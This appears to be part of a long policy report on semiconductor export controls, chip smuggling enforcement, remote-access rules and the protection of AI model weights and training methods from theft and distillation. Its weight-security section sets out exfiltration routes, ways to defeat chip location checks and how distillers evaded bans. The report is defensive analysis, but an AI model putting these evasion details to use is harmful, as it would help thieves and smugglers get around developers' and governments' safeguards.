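| Equipment or material | Chinese suppliers' share in China |
|---|---|
| All chipmaking equipment | 35%, up from about 10% three years earlier |
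| Etching and deposition | More than 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| Photoresist for immersion DUV | Less than 1% |

Naura, China's largest toolmaker, took in 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue in all of 2020. Since the end of 2025, Chinese plants adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic companies, which guarantees customers for toolmakers like Naura.

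A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source, which it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made and would be ready for commercial use in three to five years. Jo reports that its performance was far below commercial requirements and that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their controls were pointless.

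Another Chinese group, in Harbin, has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines use about 600. Less light means longer exposures and fewer wafers an hour. A complete machine would also need mirrors, a wafer stage and software.

### The June 2026 forecast

A month before the news about Aishengna, Low and colleagues forecast that China would reach large-scale commercial use of its own 7 nm-capable DUV machines in the mid-2030s. They measured how long the same progress had taken abroad and added that time to a date in China's development.

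| Starting point in China | Comparable point abroad | Years from there to the goal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE's founding, 2002 | First DUV machine, 1988 | 30 | 2032 |
| SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | ASML's first, 1991 | 27 | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | Similar ASML machines, 2007 | 8 to 11 | 2033–2036 |

The July news does not strictly contradict the forecast, which was about large-scale commercial use. The five machines still need testing, and nobody has shown that they can make 7 nm chips in quantity. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless treated the news as an embarrassment for the forecast, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent in a day.

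The new information changes the estimate surprisingly little. If China's 2026 machine matches ASML's model from about 2008, and China takes the same seven years ASML took to develop a machine suited to 7 nm work, it would have one in 2033. TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm three years after that ASML machine appeared, so the same lag would put commercial production with China's machine in 2036.

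But the method probably makes the date too late. It uses the original developers' pace as a measure of difficulty, but they spent part of that time waiting for demand, since nobody needed a machine for 7 nm chips in 1995. The rest of the industry also had to invent the transistors, materials and etching methods that such chips require. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, so a new Chinese machine can be used in an existing process. Low and colleagues say that China can skip dead ends, buy foreign parts, hire experienced engineers and use AI for some of the development work. They left these advantages out of the basic calculation because nobody knows how many years each would save.

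Analysts at the bank UBS expected China to mass-produce immersion machines in two to five years, according to TNW, but not to have a viable EUV machine within a decade. The UBS estimate and the June forecast could both be right, because China might build many machines suited to 28 nm chips by 2030 and need several more years to make them good enough for 7 nm. People who agree about the facts could say that China will "have DUV" in 2026, 2030 or 2036, depending on which milestone they mean. Policy should be based on when Chinese machines can replace the ones under export control. That seems more likely to happen around 2030 than 2035, provided that Japan keeps supplying parts.

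### From a first machine to reliable volume

A production machine has to do more than print a correct pattern, as a first machine must. It has to print that pattern thousands of times a day with almost no variation, and restart quickly when something breaks. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said of the July news that the real tests were yield, alignment between layers, speed and reliability over thousands of runs.

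Aishengna has published none of these figures, but an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose its machine processes 100 wafers an hour and runs 60 per cent of the time, while ASML's processes 330 and runs 90 per cent of the time:

Chinese machine: 100 × 0.6 = 60 wafers an hour

ASML machine: 330 × 0.9 = 297 wafers an hour

Five Chinese machines would match the output of one from ASML, so the 20 planned for 2027 would add the capacity of four ASML machines. Poorer alignment would further reduce the number of good chips, especially with multipatterning.

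To improve a machine, its maker needs customers who run it on real wafers and report what went wrong. TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team". Chinese toolmakers long lacked such customers. SMEE built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has never sold it commercially, and in 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's machine since September 2025, and this testing may be more important than the number of machines Aishengna builds. A repeat order from a chipmaker after a year of use would be better evidence of progress than any announcement by the toolmaker.

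### Did the controls cause the substitution?

Critics argue that the controls created the competitors they were meant to hold back, and the timing supports them. Huawei began supporting domestic toolmakers after it lost access to TSMC in 2020. Yuliangsheng dates from 2022. Aishengna dates from August 2023, after the Japanese controls began and before the Dutch ones did. The domestic share of Chinese equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years after the October 2022 rule.

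Defenders of export controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign machines long before anyone refused to sell them. The state set up SMEE in 2002 to build a DUV machine and started another lithography programme in 2008. In 2014 it announced a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. It has also built up industries, such as solar panels, where no foreign government was withholding equipment.

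Export controls have held back China's ability to make chips, as intended, but they have probably also brought forward its ability to make chipmaking machines, perhaps by several years. China had the money and the ambition to build these machines before the controls, but its chipmakers preferred ASML's, and SMEE's products went largely unsold. The controls gave those chipmakers a reason to put up with worse equipment while it improved. Without the controls, SMIC could have bought EUV machines from 2019 and would very likely be making far more AI processors, and better ones, than it can today.

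The balance is different for each kind of machine. Withholding EUV machines has set China back seven years so far, with no replacement in sight, and the case for continuing is strong. A ban on DUV sales would now come after China has stockpiled the machines and as it begins to produce its own. TNW argues that the Dutch licence on DUV machines will lose its force well before China closes the wider technology gap. Controls on servicing and parts would reach further, since they could affect both the ASML machines in Chinese plants and the Chinese machines that use Japanese components. They would also give every Chinese plant, including those making chips for cars and appliances, a reason to abandon ASML as soon as it can. Governments that intend to use these controls will get more from them now than in 2030.

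## Making controls hold across allies, third countries and remote users

Withholding parts for chipmaking machines works only if Japan and the Netherlands withhold them too, and most export controls depend on other countries in some way. The table lists the main gaps in American controls and how the United States has responded.

| Leak | Main American response | What the response misses |
|---|---|---|
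| An ally's company sells an equivalent product | Control lists agreed with allies | False paperwork and weak enforcement abroad |
| A foreign factory makes the product with American parts or machines | De minimis and foreign direct product rules | Products made without American technology |
| A Chinese company buys through a branch abroad | A test based on where the company has its headquarters | Companies that hide who owns them |
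| A Chinese company rents computing power abroad | The data-centre rule of November 2026 | Customers below the threshold |
| A buyer abroad forwards the goods to China | Licences for more countries, inspections, prosecutions | Routes through countries that need no licence |

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's members agreed on what to control, but each issued its own licences and policed its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad for about $17 million. The machines had nine axes of movement, so they could cut the complicated curves of a ship's propeller. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controllers. CoCom barred such sales, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model.

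An employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985. The ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and reopened the matter only after American officials pressed it to do so.

The Pentagon said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Propellers create bubbles that collapse noisily, and accurately cut blades create fewer. Members of Congress cited estimates that restoring the American lead in detecting submarines would cost up to $30 billion.

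The dates don't fit this claim well, because Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter in the late 1970s, before the first machine arrived. The American spy John Walker had also told the Soviets how easily the US Navy could track their submarines, which gave them a reason to quiet their pumps and gears as well as their propellers. Norwegian police later found that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines. The Toshiba machines probably helped the shipyard produce good propellers faster, but nobody has established how much of the improvement came from them.

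A Tokyo court gave two Toshiba Machine employees suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of the price of the machines. Congress imposed much harsher penalties in 1988, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barring the two parent companies from most US government contracts for the same period. Toshiba's chairman and president had already resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to five and hired more licensing staff.

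The Bucy task force had wanted to cut off know-how to any CoCom country that let strategic technology leak. Congress punished the companies instead, which did less damage to the alliance and still led Japan to enforce its rules more strictly. But the threat of sanctions worked because Toshiba needed the American market, and it came only after the machines had been running for years.

### Goods made abroad with American technology

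The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make in their own countries. The de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule covers products made with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

Suppose a South Korean company sells an AI processor card to a buyer in Shanghai for $10,000. The company designed the processor itself, and a foundry in Taiwan made it. The card has a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, above the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for China. It contains $2,500 worth of American parts, of which $1,500 worth would need a licence if someone sent them to China separately. An exporter would work through the rules like this:

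1. The card is not American-made and is not leaving from the United States, so American law does not automatically apply.
2. Under the de minimis rule, only the controlled parts count: 1,500 ÷ 10,000 = 15 per cent. The usual limit for China is 25 per cent, so this rule does not cover the card. For a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 per cent.
3. The Taiwanese foundry used American chipmaking machines, so the foreign direct product rule does cover the card.
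4. The card's performance is above the limit for China, so the South Korean company needs an American licence.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control chips made abroad with American equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Hardly any advanced foundry works without that equipment, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips. The United States used a version of it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

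The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that the Bureau trusted to run their own controls. An ally can therefore either issue its own licences or have its companies apply to Washington, and most governments would rather issue their own.

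The rule could drive foreign companies to stop using American technology. After Congress put commercial satellites under the munitions rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The rule gives foundries a reason to stop using American etching and deposition machines, but they cannot do so quickly because the machines are so hard to replace.

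### The headquarters test

If the South Korean company sends the same card to Malaysia, whether it needs a licence depends on who is buying. Under the original 2022 rule, a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by ordering the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by requiring a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

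In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance confirming that advanced chips for Chinese companies' overseas units need a licence. Exporters had some reason to be unsure of this, because the Trump administration had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on AI exports in May 2025. That rule restated several older requirements, and Morrison Foerster notes that ending its enforcement left doubt about which of them still applied.

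A Chinese company can sell its foreign branch to new owners or set up a separate company in Singapore, so that the company buying controlled goods is no longer Chinese on paper. Exporters therefore have to check who owns and controls a buyer as well as where it is registered, which is difficult when the shares belong to private individuals or to a chain of other companies.

### Renting instead of buying

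Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally avoid all of these rules by renting computing power. If a Malaysian company owned the chips, a customer in Shanghai could use them over the internet without anyone exporting anything. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. That reading of the law was reasonable when few customers rented enough computing power to matter.

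The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the chips and still doesn't treat remote use as an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that will give a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a significant volume of computing power. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

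The restriction still applies to the chips after they are sold. American law treats a change in an item's use as a transfer, so a data centre in Thailand that bought chips for local customers needs an American licence before it gives a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing power, even though no chip moves. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The de minimis rule does not exempt them, because an American chip inside a foreign-made server remains controlled however small a part of the server it is.

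Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a threat. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies a lot of paperwork, but it will be hard to police because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model without anyone outside the building being able to tell.

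### Working out the threshold

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing this by a chip's own figure gives the number of chips that a Chinese customer can use without a licence:

H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

Two hundred B300s would fill 25 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, or fewer than three of its 72-chip racks. The leading American developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, so the threshold is very low by their standards.

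The threshold would still allow some serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. On 758 chips, that would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A patient developer could therefore train a model of V3's size below the threshold, but would also need computing power for the experiments before the final run.

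The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Without this, an operator with five sites could give a Chinese customer 10 million TPP at each, staying below the threshold at every site, and fast connections between the sites could let the customer train one model on 50 million TPP.

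A customer might instead rent 10 million TPP from each of five unconnected operators. Under the rule as Morrison Foerster describes it, none of the operators would need a licence. The customer would struggle to train a single large model without fast links between the sites, but it could easily run finished models because each site can run a copy independently. The rule therefore restricts training more effectively than use, as the chip limits of 2023 did. To close the gap, the bureau would have to count TPP by customer instead of by data centre, and operators would have to report what each customer rents.

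### New licences for five countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Sales to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

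The bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from their countries, require more licences or put companies there on the Entity List. CoCom worked by consent, so the United States usually had to persuade its members. None of these five countries had agreed to enforce American chip controls, and the bureau is using threats in place of that agreement.

Chip foundries also have new duties, because a foundry sees a chip's design but can't be certain who will use the chip. In 2024 researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, four years after Huawei lost access to TSMC. The order reportedly came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

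In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced the presumption that an unapproved designer's advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. A foundry could overcome it in several ways, for example if a trusted company packaging the chip confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion. The test is clever because a chip's transistor count is harder to lie about than its purpose. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its parent company is based in a place that needs a licence for AI chips.

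### What investigators have found

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because Grunewald and Fist had to rely heavily on press reports. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.2 billion.

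Prosecutions provide firmer evidence, but only about cases that investigators discovered. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), by mid-November the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In one of these cases, from Texas, the department said the accused had put a false brand name on Nvidia chips before shipping them.

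On 8 December prosecutors in New York announced new charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse a Chinese businessman of using his own companies to hide the real customers for servers made by the American company Super Micro. One of his companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the group allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

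The indictment says that some of the hidden orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres. The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly enforcement can move:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department begins investigating Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own inquiry |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for its sales records |
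| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company |
| November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Yet almost a year and a half passed between the inspection and the listing. Investigators may have wanted to gather evidence quietly, but the delay left other suppliers without a public warning.

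The United States has still not formally found that Megaspeed sent chips to China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the listing is based on a "significant risk" of diversion and includes no finding that any took place. An advantage of this low standard of proof is that a government can act without winning a criminal trial, but it also makes a listing weak evidence of what a company did.

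Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce American export controls, but lying to a supplier can be a crime under its own law. Singapore and the United States can therefore cooperate without agreeing on policy towards China.

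Some chips also reach banned users inside China. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found that universities blacklisted by the United States had obtained them. These purchases show that a ban on particular users is weak once the goods are in the country. They don't prove smuggling, because a university could have bought the chips from a Chinese dealer who had imported them legally.

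The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to enforce these controls. In 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026 to about $235 million, not much more than the price of one EUV machine. BIS must also enforce the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

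### Promises, inspections and location checks

An exporter usually asks the buyer for an end-use statement, a signed promise about where the goods will go and how they will be used. The Bucy task force distrusted such promises, and they are no better as evidence half a century later. The statement is still useful because a buyer who lies in writing is easier to prosecute, which Singapore's inquiry depends on.

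Inspections can show whether the promise is being kept, but only on the day of the visit. The replica servers described in the New York indictment would fool an inspector who just counted boxes and read labels. An inspector could ask the operator to switch on a random selection of servers and run a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time. This would take longer, and one officer covering a whole region could not do it often.

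What has changed since 1976 is that the product itself can supply evidence. A chip can hold a secret key that nobody can easily read or copy. To check its location, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number over the internet, the chip signs the number with its key, and the computer measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

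greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network may cause false alarms by making a chip seem further away than it is, but it cannot make a distant chip seem close. A replica server would fail the test because it has no key.

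A smuggler could disconnect the chip so that it no longer responds to location checks. Officials would then know that it had stopped responding but not where it was, so they would need a rule that treats a long gap in responses as a reason to inspect. Someone with enough skill might also extract the chip's key and use it to answer the check from a computer in the permitted country. A location check also does nothing about remote users, because a customer in Shanghai can use a chip that stays in Malaysia.

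The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia has developed software that lets customers check where their chips are, but customers choose whether to install it. The company strongly opposes building in a remote "kill switch" because hackers might use it too. A location check is much less risky because it only reports where a chip is. Chinese regulators nevertheless summoned Nvidia in July 2025 because they suspected that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off.

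Location checks seem well worth requiring for the five countries. They would cost little per chip and would catch the kind of fraud alleged in the New York indictment. BIS could offer faster licences to buyers who accept the checks, which would also reduce the work for its own staff.

### Objections from industry and the five countries

The law firm Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and the counting of linked sites by the deadline of 19 January 2027. An operator with sites in several countries may have to keep its Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's, which is less efficient. The firm also calls some of the bureau's statements about past business "contestable". The November rule suggests that some data centres serving Chinese companies were already breaking the law. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave their operators reason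 to think otherwise, and it would be unfair to punish them for relying on official advice.

Delay is another problem. Export licences took about two months on average even before these five countries added their applications, a long wait for a company that has already paid for a data centre's building and power supply. If the wait becomes much longer, some buyers will consider Huawei's chips, although Huawei has so far had trouble making enough for China.

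The five countries can object that the rule punishes honest buyers for their neighbours' conduct. Malaysia has perhaps the best case, since it began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025 and still came under the new licence requirement. Singapore has complained that people misread Nvidia's accounts. The company bills a large share of its sales through Singapore, but the government told parliament in February 2025 that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

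The exemption for American companies will probably cause the most resentment. BIS can defend the exemption because it can fine an American company and send investigators to its head office. But a local operator in Jakarta or São Paulo will see its American competitors get chips without waiting for a licence. A government that believes the rule is meant to win business for American cloud companies has little reason to help enforce it. American investigators need that help, and could hardly have inspected Megaspeed without the Singaporean police who joined them. The November rule also lacks a clear way for a country's position to improve, though it describes many ways for it to get worse. The United States would get more cooperation if it offered to remove a country from the list once that country had enforced its own permit system for, say, two years.

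## Keeping AI model weights and training methods secret

Controls on chips and data centres limit the computing power a rival can use to train an AI model. They matter much less if the rival can steal a finished model or learn to train one with far fewer chips. No US export control on model weights is in force, so for now the secrecy of AI models depends mainly on the companies that build them.

| Part of the model | How rivals usually get it | How long it is likely to stay valuable and secret |
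|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stealing a file | Until a freely available model is as good, recently a matter of months |
| Training methods | Papers, new staff, independent discovery | Weeks to a few years |
| Data | Contractors and suppliers | Web text was never secret; specially written examples may stay secret for years |
| Outputs | Buying them | No time at all once the service opens |

### Why stolen weights are so useful

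Someone who copies a model's weights has an exact copy of the model and can duplicate it for almost nothing, whereas someone who buys a jet engine still can't make another. Running the model takes suitable chips and fairly ordinary engineering.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte. The file is 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model. Serving millions of customers would take thousands of servers, which chip controls would still restrict, but an intelligence agency might need only a few.

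Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards, but the weights reveal only some of the methods used to train it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The method is of little use, however, to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

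The best natural defence of weights is their size. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the trillion-parameter model would take about two hours to steal:

1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

If the developer limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving security staff a reasonable chance of noticing it. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 and hopes to make them so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights undetected.

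A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below what it needs to send answers to its customers. Attackers can shrink the weights file by storing each number less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat worse. They can also avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a memory card, since one the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The limit doesn't protect training methods, because a ten-page description of one would pass through the 10-megabit connection in about a fortieth of a second.

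### RAND's five security levels

How much security a developer needs depends on who wants the weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what the attack involves |
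|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

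RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so stealing one for $10 million would be far cheaper. These figures are expert judgements, and nobody can be sure that a company at a given security level would stop an attacker at the matching level.

According to the 2024 report, level 5 was impossible at the time, and achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. A first version of detailed requirements for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026.

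### What the companies say about their security

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. The standard is meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the standard did not cover state attackers with new techniques or "sophisticated insiders", because stopping them would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic had widened this exclusion about a week before the standard took effect,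 according to its policy log. RAND's level 3 includes protection against theft by a senior researcher, so in this respect at least Anthropic was aiming below it.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported errors in its security processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. It considered them tolerable for that model but not for much more capable ones. The same month, an outsider warned the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to gain access to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not take the weights, which they didn't need in order to use the model.

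Other companies' statements are harder to compare with RAND's levels. OpenAI has said its research systems block outgoing connections unless staff have approved the destination. In 2025 OpenAI said it was working with US officials, including those responsible for export controls, on the security of its projects in partner countries. Outsiders can rarely test what any of these companies say about their own security.

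### How training methods leak

RAND's 2026 report covers what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

The most valuable methods are often no harder to steal than trivial ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough that a spy could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways methods could leak. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or parties.

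AI methods used to spread mainly through published papers. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding the size, data and training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying the release of generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. These examples suggest that leading companies publish much less than they did, but the change is hard to measure reliably because outsiders don't know how much there is to publish. Some Chinese developers have been more open. DeepSeek described its methods in detail when it released its V3 and R1 models, so American companies could learn from a competitor they were trying to stay ahead of.

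The second route is staff changing companies. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can switch companies immediately and take what they remember with them. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, had eight authors, all of whom eventually left Google. Taking documents is riskier. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He had pasted text from company files into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files were too small for a limit on outgoing data to catch.

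Rivals can also work out a method themselves, especially once they have seen it work in a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and published its method. US officials doubt that DeepSeek did this alone. But users of o1 could see that longer reasoning produced better answers, and OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

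The eight-month figure gives a rough way to estimate how long a secret method keeps its value:

lead in months ≈ 8 × log₂(saving in computing power)

If a secret method cuts the computing needed to a quarter, rivals would take about 16 months to make the same gain by other means. If it cuts the computing to two-thirds, they would take less than five months. These estimates assume that the computing needed keeps halving about every eight months, the average pace from 2012 to 2023, when companies published far more. If they all stop publishing, each secret may last longer, but AI models that do research themselves could shorten that time.

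### Dividing the knowledge up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets into compartments, so that each employee knows only those needed for their work. They give the hypothetical example of a researcher who prepares training data and wants to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different mixtures of that data.

At security level 3, someone on the team working on the secret training recipe writes a summary for a colleague outside the team, leaving out the techniques, and sends it through a channel that security staff monitor. At level 5, the highest, the colleague does not know who works on the recipe. Two team members write the summary in a separate secure building, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a storage device. Level 5 also rules out remote work on secret methods, restricts travel and may require employees to live on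 site.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels, which are mostly good ordinary security. They disagreed about whether the protection at the higher levels justified the damage to research. A company in a fast-moving field could easily lose more time to the higher-level procedures than a rival would gain from the secret.

Training data, too, is only partly secret. Anyone can collect text from the web, so the secrets are how a developer filters it and the examples and practice tasks it pays people to write. Many contractors see these examples and tasks, and one supplier may work for several competing developers. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which prepared data for Google, Meta and xAI, had left confidential project documents open to anyone with the link.

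### Learning from the finished product

A company that sells a model's answers can't keep those answers secret, and a competitor can learn from them by distillation. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. It doesn't need the weights or need to know how the company made the stronger model. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

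The reasoning that leads to an answer is usually worth more to a competitor than the answer alone, which is partly why companies hide it. At $15 per million tokens (words or parts of words), a competitor could buy 10 billion tokens of answers for only $150,000. These would take up about 40 gigabytes, a twenty-fifth of the size of the trillion-parameter model, and the company would send them out in millions of separate replies to what look like ordinary customers.

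In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly got around regional bans by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

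The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found and subtly alter the answers they gave to suspected distillers. The last measure could also give honest customers worse answers without their knowing why.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It is right about the technique, and the American agencies also call distillation legitimate in general. They object that the six companies used false identities and broke the terms of service. The following day Anthropic published its own threat report, which named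 Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies consider distillation the core of the six companies' strategy for catching up with American models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention it only as one of the innovations that helped DeepSeek compete with American models with much less computing power.

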